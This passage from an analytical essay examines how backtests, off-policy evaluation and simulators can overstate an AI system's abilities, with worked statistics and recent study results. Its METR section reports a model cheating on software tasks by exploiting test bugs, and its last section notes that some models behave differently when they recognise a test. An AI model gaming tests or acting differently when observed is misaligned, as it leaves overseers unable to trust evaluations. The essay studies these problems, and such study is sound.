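However, Ye and colleagues used the outcomes to choose the questions. A language model searched the archive for each of 3,427 settled markets and rated how strongly the posts supported the side that won. The researchers kept only the markets where that support was strong. This probably exaggerates how much reading Reddit helps, because it favours questions on which early discussion pointed the right way, and a forecaster in 2025 couldn't have known which questions those were.

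They also balanced the answers, so that 51% of the markets in the test ended in no, compared with 83% of the original markets. A sensible habit of leaning towards no therefore helps less in the test than it would in real life. The archive ends in January 2026, so a model trained on later text would need a newer one.

### Sealing the model itself

The only complete way to keep knowledge of the outcome out of a test that starts from 1911 or 2008 is to use a model trained on no later text, which is difficult to build. Talkie, whose training text is supposed to end in 1930, correctly names Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and Levine and colleagues report that it also shows knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Part of the problem is that old books often have newer introductions and footnotes. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) mentions a Chinese model trained on text from before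 1424, whose developer later found eighteenth-century editorial material in 19% of the documents.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) took more care than most to keep out later knowledge. The researchers trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of text dated before 1913. They taught it to answer questions with example answers made only of words from an old source passage and common words such as "the", to avoid a modern chatbot's influence. TypewriterLM still showed knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced both to journals whose later volumes passed the date filter because the library had catalogued them under the year the series began.

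Such leaks were rare. The version of TypewriterLM with the most leakage gave correct information about 0.6% of the later events it was asked about. But it did so for only 20% of the earlier events, so poor recall probably explains some of its failures on the later ones.

The table shows how much the seal reduces ability, using Luo and colleagues' results on an easy set of grade-school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

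| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

GPT-2 XL is old by AI standards and has about a fifth of TypewriterLM's parameters, yet it scores higher. Modern wording explains part of the gap. When the researchers rewrote a different test, about everyday situations, in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%, which still left Qwen3-4B well ahead.

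Models with later cutoffs have more text to learn from. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes ChronoGPT, a series of models with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024, so an examiner could test a version trained only on text from before the 2008 crisis. But according to Luo and colleagues, the largest models in such yearly families have about 4 billion parameters, and nobody would make the claim about the store chain for a model of that size.

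If TypewriterLM failed to find general relativity, the reason could be that the model is weak, as with talkie. Success would be very surprising, and would show that a model can find the theory from old text. It still wouldn't measure the capability of the modern system in question, although we could reasonably expect a stronger model trained in the same way to do at least as well.

The examiner could instead keep the strong model and disguise the event, as Mishra and colleagues originally did. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a similar attempt with episodes from the history of science. A model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two explanations reinterpreted the existing theory. It was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% of the time, about chance, with the names replaced. The exception was relativity, which it got right every time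 because the formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

### What the examiner gives away

Even if a model had no access to knowledge from after the cutoff, the person setting the test would know the answer, and that can influence the choice of cutoff. Hassabis's cutoff is 1911, by which time Einstein had published special relativity and the equivalence principle. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes the 1915 equations of general relativity as the end of a decade-long effort, so the model would start more than halfway through it.

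The cutoff date greatly affects how much help a model gets from its training data. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) compares theories by how well they fit the physics that scientists already accept. General relativity would have looked very unlikely by the standards of 1900, but by those of 1915, which included special relativity, it would have looked better than Newton's theory even before the decisive observations. An examiner who picks 1911 as the cutoff therefore gives the model much of the framework in which general relativity makes sense. *GPT-1905*, a model with 3.29 billion parameters whose training text stops just before special relativity, would have to work out much more on its own.

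The evidence chosen for the test can reveal just as much about the outcome. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) lists Einstein's starting points as the constant speed of light, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, the equivalence principle and the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. A model given these four items no longer has to pick them out of everything else that puzzled physicists in 1911. The version of the test that Shalyt and colleagues describe, with its selected observations and consistency constraints, has the same problem.

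The question itself can also reveal part of the outcome. A model asked "How can gravity be reconciled with special relativity?" learns that the two conflict and that the conflict is worth solving. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a model trained on pre-1900 text, comes with a set of ready-made physics contradictions for evaluating it, and Mishra and colleagues give their models a written problem in AInstein. In both cases, someone else has already found the puzzle. Wolf was a top student partly because he could tell where "the exam's creators were taking us", and this kind of test rewards that skill. Solving a well-chosen puzzle can still take real ability, but an examiner learns little about whether the system would have noticed it.

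An examiner could give a model sealed off from later knowledge the physics of 1911 and ask only what deserves investigation. The model might produce a thousand proposals, and a judge who has studied general relativity would easily spot the one that resembles it. The judge would then be using hindsight to do the hard part, which is choosing the right proposal. It would be fairer to make the model choose one proposal and develop it before anyone sees its answers. The examiner could also run the test on fields and dates where no breakthrough followed, to see whether the model predicts one anyway.

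The store chain example has a simpler version of the same problem. In a backtest set in January 2008, being asked whether the chain should postpone its new stores strongly suggests that the answer is yes. An examiner could ask the same question at fifty randomly chosen dates, so that being asked it no longer suggests a crash.

### Comparing systems on a leaky test

Defenders of backtesting can reply that a flawed test can still show which of two systems is better. Paleka and colleagues, who are among its critics, accept that some flaws may leave rankings intact. If a leak moves both systems' forecasts the same fraction w of the way towards the outcomes, it multiplies both Brier scores by (1 − w)², and the better forecaster still gets the better score.

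But systems rarely benefit equally from leakage. Suppose one system has a Brier score of 0.20 with no leakage. Another would score 0.24 without leakage, but leakage moves each of its forecasts a tenth of the way to the actual outcome. Its score becomes 0.24 × 0.9² ≈ 0.194, so it ranks above the first system. The defence works best when the two systems share a model and a set of pages, as when an examiner compares two harnesses. It works badly for models from different companies with different training cutoffs.

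Zhang and Stadie try to make that harder comparison usable by estimating the effect of leakage and subtracting it. They pair the model under test with a control model that can't have seen the answers and whose accuracy at genuine forecasting declines at a similar rate over time. If the tested model's advantage on older questions is larger than the control's, they attribute the difference to leakage. After this adjustment, five models that had looked suspicious showed no significant sign of leakage. In a separate test, they compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that related models had made in real time, and found a jump of 0.078 in GPT-5.5's score at its December 2025 cutoff, which they attribute to contamination.

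These corrections are too coarse to show that one system is slightly better than another, though a corrected backtest could support a claim that it is far better. The tests that found no leaks could reliably detect only those with an effect of about 0.05 or more, five times the 0.01 lead in the earlier example.

None of this does much to support a claim that an AI is superhuman, because the human forecasters of January 2008 didn't know the outcome, so any leakage favours the AI. A poor result would be easier to interpret. If a system that had read about the financial crisis still forecast it worse than economists did at the time, it would be hard to call the system superhuman, unless it had been avoiding using that information.

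## Whether records and simulators can show what an untried action would do

Suppose an examiner could keep all knowledge of the outcome out of a backtest set in January 2008, and the system advised the store chain to turn a third of its shops into warehouses for home delivery. The chain actually kept its shops, so the examiner can look up how that turned out, but no record shows what the chain would have earned by converting them.

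This problem grows as the system improves. It is easy to score an AI that recommends what the executives did anyway. But the claim that it's better than every living executive depends on the cases where it would do something else, and the records don't show what would have happened in those cases. AlphaGo's Move 37 is a small example. The move went against expert intuition, so a library of expert games would have been a poor guide to its quality, which became clear as the game continued.

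The examiner can look for similar situations in which somebody took the action, or use a simulator to calculate what would have followed. Both methods work well in some conditions, but those conditions rarely hold when a chief executive does something new.

### Scoring a new rule with old records

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Off-policy evaluation uses records of an old policy to estimate how well a new one would do. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) gives the example of traders who backtest a strategy before risking money on it.

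Suppose the chain used to email discount coupons to its customers at random, with a coin flip for each one. An AI proposes to send coupons only to customers who haven't visited in the past month. The examiner can estimate the profit from this rule without sending any more emails, because in about half the records the coin happened to land the way the AI would have chosen. The usual formula, which statisticians call importance sampling, is

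estimated value = (1/n) × Σ [π(a|s) / μ(a|s)] × r

Here n is the number of records, s is the customer's situation, a is the action the chain took, and r is the resulting profit. π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy would take that action in that situation, and μ(a|s) is the probability that the old policy took it. In this example the ratio π(a|s)/μ(a|s) is 1/0.5 = 2 when the coin flip matched the AI's choice and 0 when it didn't.

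| Customer | Visited in the past month? | Coin flip | AI's choice | Ratio | Profit | Ratio × profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Coupon | No coupon | 0 | $6 | $0 |
| B | Yes | No coupon | No coupon | 2 | $10 | $20 |
| C | No | Coupon | Coupon | 2 | $4 | $8 |
| D | No | No coupon | Coupon | 0 | $1 | $0 |
| Average | | | | | $5.25 | $7.00 |

Assigning coupons by coin flip earned $5.25 per customer, and the estimate for the AI's rule is $7. Four customers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but with thousands it would converge on the right answer. The examiner never has to guess what customer A would have spent without a coupon, because the records include spending by customers like B, who didn't get one.

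The method depends on the coupons having been assigned by coin flip. If a manager had instead sent them to customers who seemed about to leave, the customers who got coupons would have differed from the others in ways that the record may not include. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, call this kind of weighting the gold standard when the old decisions were random, but invalid otherwise. An examiner can try to estimate the old probabilities from the data, but has to assume that no hidden factor influenced both the decision and the result. That assumption may not hold for store closures, because executives close stores that are doing badly, often for reasons that nobody wrote down.

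### Long plans run out of matches

Offering a coupon is a single decision, but an executive makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. To score a whole plan by importance sampling, the examiner multiplies the ratios for all its steps, so a record counts only if it matches the plan at every step.

If the old policy chose between two equally likely actions at each step, a new ten-step plan would match about one record in 1,024 (2¹⁰), and a twenty-step plan about one in a million (2²⁰). With 10,000 records, the examiner would have about ten matches for the ten-step plan, but only a 1% chance of any match for the twenty-step plan. If a chain of 300 stores had chosen randomly between two actions in each store every month for ten months, there would be a 25% chance that at least one store had followed the AI's plan throughout.

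The uncertainty of the estimate can grow exponentially with the number of steps, a problem Yin and colleagues call the "curse of horizon". No method avoids it in general without further assumptions.

The most useful assumption is that situations recur. Suppose all that matters about a store each month is whether its stock is high or low. The examiner then needs to know only what each action did at each stock level in each month, and doesn't need a store that followed the entire plan. With 10 months, two stock levels and two actions, there are 40 combinations. If the records are spread evenly, 300 stores provide about 75 examples of each. From these, the examiner can estimate how often the new plan would lead to each stock level and how much it would earn there. Yin and colleagues describe several such methods, known as marginalized importance sampling. For the best of them, the average squared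 error grows only with the square of the number of steps.

Other shortcuts are less dependable. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) compares standard importance sampling with two popular refinements and reports the surprising finding that neither is guaranteed to reduce uncertainty for plans of limited length. Whether they help depends on the structure of the problem.

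Decisions about stock levels recur every month, so these methods suit the routine parts of running a chain. The decision whether to buy a particular rival in January 2008 came up only once. An examiner could pool it with other acquisitions, but would have to judge which ones were similar enough, and the result would depend on that judgment as much as on the data.

### Actions that nobody took

So far every action in the new plan has appeared somewhere in the records. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) gives the formal condition, "full support", which requires that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new policy might take in the same situation. If the old policy had no chance of taking an action, importance sampling gives no estimate for it, because the ratio would have zero in the denominator and there would be no record to multiply by the ratio.

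If the AI's plan includes an action that the chain never took, the formula adds up the records that do match and leaves the new action out, as though it had earned nothing. A careless examiner might not notice this omission, which could make a brilliant idea look worthless or hide a disaster. More records of ordinary trading wouldn't help, because they contain no information about a store format that nobody has built. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) makes this point about unchosen actions in general.

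Statisticians often drop the unsupported cases or limit their weight. This makes the estimate more stable, but *DOLCE* (2025) points out that it usually changes the question to how well the new policy would do in cases where the old one had already tried the same actions. That question is reasonable for a slightly improved coupon rule, but for an allegedly superhuman AI executive it leaves out the decisions that prompted the test.

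It may still be possible to put limits on the answer. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) assumes that similar cases have similar results, and calculates the best and worst outcomes consistent with the data. Suppose the chain has always charged between $2 and $3 for a sandwich, and a typical store's weekly profit from sandwiches is $1,000 at $3. If a 10-cent change in price never changes that profit by more than $50, then the profit at $3.20 would be between $900 and $1,100. At $5 it would be between $0 and $2,000, a range too wide to be much use.

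The limits widen as the action gets further from anything in the record. They also depend on the $50 figure, which is itself an assumption about prices that nobody charged. For sandwiches there is at least a natural scale for measuring that distance, but nobody knows how far buying a rival is from not buying one.

### How errors build up in a simulator

A simulator will produce a sales figure for the $5 sandwich because a programmer has written a rule for how many people would buy it. If nobody has ever charged $5, that rule is an extrapolation from lower prices, a theory about shoppers, or a guess, and the simulator's output doesn't show which.

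The simulation lemma sets a limit on how much damage such errors can do. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

V is the total reward a plan would earn on average in the real world, and V̂ is the same total in the simulator. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and each step's reward counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is slightly less than 1. ε_R is the simulator's largest error in the reward for a single step. ε_T is its largest error in the probabilities of what happens next, measured by adding up the differences over all possible outcomes. If the simulator's largest such error makes one outcome 1 percentage point too likely and another 1 percentage point too unlikely, ε_T is 0.02.

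The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. It is squared in the second term, so in a long plan, mistakes about what happens next do much more harm than equally large mistakes about rewards. For example, a simulator that misstates today's profit makes one error, but if it wrongly predicts that a customer will stay, it can also get the profit wrong on every later day.

With γ = 0.99, about 100 steps matter and the most a plan can earn is 100. If the simulator gets every reward right but has an ε_T of 0.02, the lemma allows the simulated total to be wrong by as much as 99, which makes it nearly useless as a guarantee. Lobel and Parr show that the lemma is too pessimistic, because it goes on adding errors in cases where the simulation has already gone astray. Their improved bound is

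|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

which comes to about 50 in this example. They also construct a case in which the error is exactly that large, so nobody can improve the bound further without extra assumptions.

Their reasoning is easier to follow as a chance of departing from reality. If the simulation has at most a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, then after two steps at least 0.99 × 0.99 of it is still right, and after t steps at least 0.99ᵗ. The chance that it has departed from reality somewhere along the way is therefore up to

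1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

after 100 steps. Over 500 steps, the length of a CEO-Bench run in days, it reaches 99.3%. To keep the risk below 10% for 500 days, the daily error would have to be about 0.02%, or one in 4,700. No one has a model of shoppers that good.

These are worst cases, and many simulator errors don't matter. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a room in which a television shows static. A simulator that leaves out the static is wrong at every step about what the room looks like, yet it can predict perfectly how well a plan would work there. A simulated store can likewise get every customer's name wrong and still get the profit right. Errors can also cancel out, or the examiner can keep them from building up by correcting the simulator with real sales figures each month, though this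 correction only works for a plan that is already running in a real company.

A larger difficulty is that ε_T has to cover every situation the plan might lead to. An examiner can measure a simulator's errors for ordinary weeks by comparing its predictions with the accounts, but not for situations the chain has never been in. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma that measures the simulator's errors only on the kind of data used to build it. This version adds a term for how much the new policy differs from the one that produced the data, so the guarantee weakens as the AI's plan becomes more original.

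### Why a better planner finds more errors

The lemma treats the plan as given, but in practice the AI searches for the plan with the highest score. A plan can score highly because it is good or because of a mistake in the simulator.

Suppose the programmers of a simulated store chain forgot to limit how much unsold stock a shop can return for a refund. A mediocre planner might never notice, but a very good one would discover that it can fill every shop with goods at no risk, and would build its whole strategy around returns. Its enormous simulated profits would disappear in any real company with a real supplier. Dann and colleagues argue that powerful optimizers inevitably find such flaws, and that average accuracy offers little protection. A simulator can be right 99% of the time but wrong about one event that the planner learns to cause repeatedly.

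The score can mislead even without a flaw this obvious. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the simulator scores each with a random error that follows a bell curve. The plan with the highest score is the one whose error raised its score the most. On average, that score will be about 3.2 standard deviations too high, and the excess grows with the number of plans.

| Equally good plans compared | How much the winner's score overstates its value, in standard deviations |
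|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

If the simulator's estimate of annual profit is typically off by $2 million, the plan with the highest estimate among 1,000 equally profitable plans will look about $6.5 million more profitable than it is. This matters for Skyfall, whose AI chief executive is meant to choose among thousands of simulated decisions.

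Searching is still worthwhile when the plans differ in quality. If their true values vary as much as the simulator's errors do, the AI has found a good plan, but the examiner should expect only about half of its apparent lead over the average plan to be real.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect one of its names. It is also called the winner's curse, a term from auctions in which nobody knows exactly what the prize is worth and the winner tends to be the bidder who overestimated its value most. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces both terms and warns that the effect can occur even with a highly accurate model.

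Running the winning plan again on a new sequence of simulated customers will reveal whether a lucky sequence made the plan look better than it is. It won't reveal errors that come from the simulator's rules, because every new run will repeat them.

### A 60% improvement that didn't exist

Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of *Management Science*, a leading journal, to see how often researchers make this mistake. They found 55 papers that built a model from data, used it to choose better decisions, and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 relied on a model's predictions to judge the improvement, and 35 of those used the same model that had chosen the decisions.

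A model's accuracy isn't enough to justify this, though the researchers often defended it that way. Bastani and colleagues show why with a simple example. In terms of the store chain, suppose profit rises steadily with the price of an item, reaches $100 an hour at $9.90, and then falls to zero at $10 because everyone stops buying. An analyst has data on every price from $0 to $10 and fits a straight line through the origin. The line is very accurate, with a typical error of about $6 an hour. But it implies that the best price is $10, where it predicts a profit of $99.50 an hour and the true profit is zero.

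The common precaution of choosing the price with one set of data and checking it with a model built from another doesn't help here, because the second straight line would be the same as the first. More data, or data from randomly chosen prices, wouldn't help either. The example is artificial, but Bastani and colleagues expect more room for such errors in real problems, where a decision depends on dozens of variables instead of one.

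Several countries have used algorithms to choose a city for each refugee, aiming to help more of them find work. Published estimates put the gain in employment at 22% to 75%. To test such estimates, Bastani and colleagues created an artificial population that closely resembled the real one, but in which no way of assigning people to cities could do better than chance. The standard method for estimating the gain still reported one of around 60%.

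The real programmes may still have worked. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, one of the original teams re-estimated the gains without relying on a model's guesses, which was possible because refugees had actually gone to each of the cities. An examiner can do the same for any decision that people have already made in enough similar cases, but for a new kind of decision the examiner has only the model.

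Better simulators can reduce the problem. Dann and colleagues describe two established approaches. One is to build several simulators and look for plans that work in all of them, which helps if the simulators make different mistakes. The other is to penalise actions unlike those in the data. That is sensible for a company that wants to avoid disasters, but in a test of superhuman ability it would also penalise originality.

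Their own proposal is to train the simulator against an opponent. The opponent searches for the plan whose simulated value is furthest from its real value, and the simulator then improves on that plan:

min over simulators, max over plans: |V(real) − V(simulated)|

In experiments on computer control tasks, this reduced prediction errors in the situations that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in the simulator did almost as well as possible in the environment it imitated. But someone has to supply the real value. Researchers working on a control task can collect more data whenever the opponent finds a weak spot, but a retailer can't run a thousand bad strategies in its shops to find out where its simulator is wrong.

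### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

AI systems can exploit flaws in a test even when the test doesn't simulate the outside world. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported a case of this in June. METR gives models software tasks of various lengths and estimates their "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time, not how long the model can run.

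METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. The estimate of the model's ability depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
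| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Depending on the estimate, the model could handle a task that takes a day and a half or one that takes nearly seven weeks, assuming a 40-hour working week. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

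METR wanted to know what the model would have done if it had followed the rules, but it had no record of that, so each treatment relies on an assumption. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, which may be untrue, and counting them as successes assumes that it could have. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and the upper end of the interval rose to more than five years of full-time work.

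METR's own test couldn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol was far ahead of other leading models. METR judged that it probably wasn't, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another examiner might have obtained different figures from the same model.

### Does a simulator need real data first?

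Simulating the world from its basic laws might remove a simulator's mistakes. Isaac King argued for this in a comment on *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, an Understanding AI article by the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Lee had argued that success at chess is little evidence of success elsewhere. Chess has simple, fixed rules, so a computer can look many moves ahead, and Lee thought most real problems aren't like that.

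King replied in the Understanding AI discussion that the real world also follows "a set of relatively simple deterministic rules called 'physics'". He thinks the difference is one of size. A chess player has about 35 possible moves per turn and the world offers vastly more, but even chess is far too large to search completely, so programs succeed by ignoring most of the possibilities. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned which ones to ignore by playing against itself, without studying human games. King added that AI systems also play StarCraft better than almost everyone, even though players can't see much of what their opponent is doing.

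In his reply, Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, Lee agrees that physical simulation works for some tasks. For example, a robot hand that OpenAI trained in a simulator could manipulate a real Rubik's Cube, with some caveats. But nobody can simulate a city or a rocket atom by atom, so programmers have to simplify, and they need real observations to know which details they can leave out. Lee concludes that "gathering data is an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation".

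Lee's main example is Waymo, the self-driving car company. By 2021 its software had driven 20 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on real roads. Lee believes the simulator was as good as it was because Waymo could check and correct it against real driving. Even so, the cars had trouble with police officers directing traffic, whose behaviour is hard to simulate because it depends on what they are thinking. The cars have probably improved since Lee wrote, but more driving on real roads would be part of the reason.

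In other cases nobody can gather the data. A government planning an invasion can't hold practice invasions to test its simulator. It would also need to know the other side's weapons, troop positions and morale, which an AI can't work out from the laws of physics. This is a strong reply to King, because even perfect rules predict the future only from a known starting point, and much of what matters about an army or a company is in people's heads.

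Lee also warns that a simulator is likely to leave out any failure that the rocket's designers didn't think of. For example, rockets have failed because fuel sloshed around inside the tank. A simulator can predict this if its designers include sloshing, but designers who knew about the danger could have built a better tank in the first place.

In the comments on his first article, Lee gave another reason for testing real rockets. A supplier might provide a part that differs from its specification, so the real rocket wouldn't match the simulated one. One reader answered that someone could inspect the part, and that engineers use simulation and what the profession already knows to get a new skyscraper design right the first time, rather than building one after another until one stays up.

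The skyscraper is a good counterexample to the idea that every new design needs its own real-world trial. It doesn't refute Lee's main point, because the simulator depends on well over a century of tests on steel and concrete. A new building combines familiar materials in a new way. An AI could be superhuman at finding such combinations, and simulation could provide convincing evidence of that ability.

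King's view therefore holds best where people know the rules and can observe the starting position. Games such as those in ARC-AGI-3 meet both conditions, and well-understood machines and structures come close. Lee's view holds where the outcome depends on people, and he gives running a company as one example.

If the store chain's AI proposed new delivery routes, a simulator could probably predict their effects well, because distances, speeds and fuel consumption are easy to measure. It would be much less reliable for the plan to turn a third of the shops into warehouses, because the outcome depends on whether customers accept home delivery, how staff react and what rivals do next.

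The chain could get some real outcomes for the untried action by converting a few randomly chosen shops and leaving the rest alone. Yin and colleagues describe methods of this type, which alternate between learning from records and trying new actions in a small number of rounds, as a middle ground between a pure backtest and full deployment. These methods don't work for decisions that can't be tried on a small scale, such as buying a rival chain.

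## Whether results from the past and from simulators hold in the real world

If the store chain converts a few shops into warehouses, it can compare their real profits with the simulator's prediction. The transfer gap is the difference between a system's result in a historical or simulated test and its result in the real world. In 2026, several research teams reported on this gap after running the same AI systems through more than one kind of test. The gap was small for weather forecasts, but so large for cryptocurrency traders that the method that did worst in the backtest did best among those that traded real money.

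### Trading on old prices and new ones

*Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 AI trading methods on the same ten large cryptocurrencies. Twenty-four of the methods are machine-learning models that predict each coin's return from 52 statistics about past prices and trading volumes, then buy the most promising coins. The other eight either learn to trade by trial and error or use a language model to choose trades.

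In the backtest, which covered 2025, all but one of the 24 machine-learning models made money, although Bitcoin fell by 7.6% that year. The other eight methods all lost money. Leakage is an unlikely explanation for the models' success, because they were trained on prices from 2021 to 2023 and the researchers used 2024 to choose their settings.

Yu and colleagues then moved 14 methods to paper trading, which uses live prices but simulated money, from 4 June to 21 September 2026. They also ran the backtest software on the same dates. The table shows the median return in each test. The 2026 backtest medians come from the returns the paper lists for each method.

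| Methods | Backtest on 2025 | Backtest on June–September 2026 | Paper trading, June–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight machine-learning models | 36.0% | −17.4% | −9.8% |
| Six other methods | −29.9% | 9.4% | 13.2% |
| Holding Bitcoin | −7.6% | 30.4% | 30.4% |

(The paper's text gives −29.9% for the six other methods in 2025, but its list of returns implies −30.9%.)

The reversal could be due to a change in the market or to execution, meaning everything that happens between a decision and a completed trade, such as delays and price movements. The 2026 backtest helps to separate these explanations. Running the same backtest software on 2026 prices instead of 2025 prices lowered the machine-learning models' median return by 53 points. Moving from the backtest to paper trading on the same dates raised it by about 8 points, so execution can't explain the fall. A return over a year isn't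 directly comparable with one over three and a half months, but the change from profit to loss is clear.

The rankings show the same thing. The paper's figures give a rank correlation of 0.96 between the 2026 backtest and paper trading, so the two put the 14 methods in almost the same order. The correlation between the 2025 backtest and paper trading is −0.48. The software imitated the exchange well, but the 2025 backtest used data from the wrong year.

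The winner's curse probably caused some of the fall, because the researchers had picked these eight machine-learning models from 24 for their strong results in 2025. The recovery of the other six is less impressive than it looks, because Bitcoin rose by 30% that summer and four of the six gained less than 17%.

Execution did matter for some individual methods. On average, a method's paper-trading return differed from its backtest on the same dates by 6.25 percentage points, and ten of the 14 methods did better in paper trading. A trader built on the language model Qwen made 11% in the backtest and 38% in paper trading. Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so part of that gap may come from different decisions rather than execution. The trading agents, which add memory and other software to a language model, took almost nine minutes on average to turn a decision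 into a trade, compared with 19 seconds for the machine-learning models, but slower methods didn't have larger gaps between backtest and paper trading.

### Four weeks with real money

From 24 August to 21 September, Yu and colleagues traded real money using four of the methods that had done best in paper trading. Three were the machine-learning models LSTM, XGBoost and TRA, and the fourth was Qwen.

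| Method | Backtest on 2025 | Backtest on the four weeks | Paper trading, four weeks | Real money, four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −68.6% | 6.2% | 10.1% | 3.7% |
| LSTM | 32.9% | −2.3% | −0.5% | −0.3% |
| XGBoost | 41.9% | −3.6% | 0.3% | −0.8% |
| TRA | 25.1% | −9.2% | −10.8% | −14.7% |
| Holding Bitcoin | −7.6% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 11.6% |

The median return with real money was −0.56%, while holding Bitcoin returned 11.63%. Qwen had the worst result of all 32 methods in the 2025 backtest but the best of the four that traded with real money. A backtest on the same four weeks ranked the methods in the same order as real trading, but nobody can run that backtest until the four weeks are over.

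Raw returns can mislead, because a method that holds a lot of cryptocurrency will do well whenever the market rises. Investors therefore also look at alpha, the part of a return that the method's exposure to the market doesn't explain. Leaving out interest on cash, the formula is

alpha = method's return − β × market's return

where β is how far the method's value typically moves, in percent, when the market moves by 1%. Suppose Bitcoin rises by 10% and a method with a β of 0.5 earns 7%. Its exposure to Bitcoin accounts for 5 points, so its alpha is 2 points.

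All four methods had negative alpha with real money. Over the four weeks, live alpha differed from backtest alpha by an average of 58.85 points and from paper-trading alpha by 28.51. These figures seem to be annual rates, because TRA's live alpha was −284% although it lost only about 15% of its money. This makes the gaps look much larger than four weeks of trading could produce. For plain returns, the average gaps were 3.2 points for the backtest and 2.9 for paper trading. Paper trading therefore predicted live alpha much better than the backtest did, but predicted returns only slightly better.

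A bad trader can also have a high alpha. In the 2025 backtest, a method based on the language model DeepSeek had the highest alpha, 278%, but lost 43% of its money in extremely volatile trading.

The difference between the intended and actual prices of trades was about six times as large with real money as in paper trading. This could explain some of the remaining gap, although Yu and colleagues don't prove this.

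The live results cover only four methods in one market, and four weeks is far too short to distinguish skill from luck in a market this volatile. They therefore don't show that AI traders in general do worse than Bitcoin. The reversal between 2025 and 2026 is stronger evidence because it involves 14 methods and appears in both the backtest and paper trading.

### Forecasting how a chatbot will behave

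Past data was a better guide when OpenAI researchers tried to predict how often a new model would misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) started with real ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model, with identifying details removed. They cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another AI model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about what the model had done. The share of bad replies was their forecast. After the model's release, the researchers measured the same share in its real conversations. Using real conversations helps because they don't look like a test, and some models behave differently when they recognise one.

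The researchers compared this method with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. They looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Where both methods could make a prediction, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%. Across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

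That correlation arises partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. A harder test is to compare the simulation with a forecast that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds, but it was no better overall. Many of the rates had hardly changed since the previous model, so "no change" was a very good guess. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer on eight.

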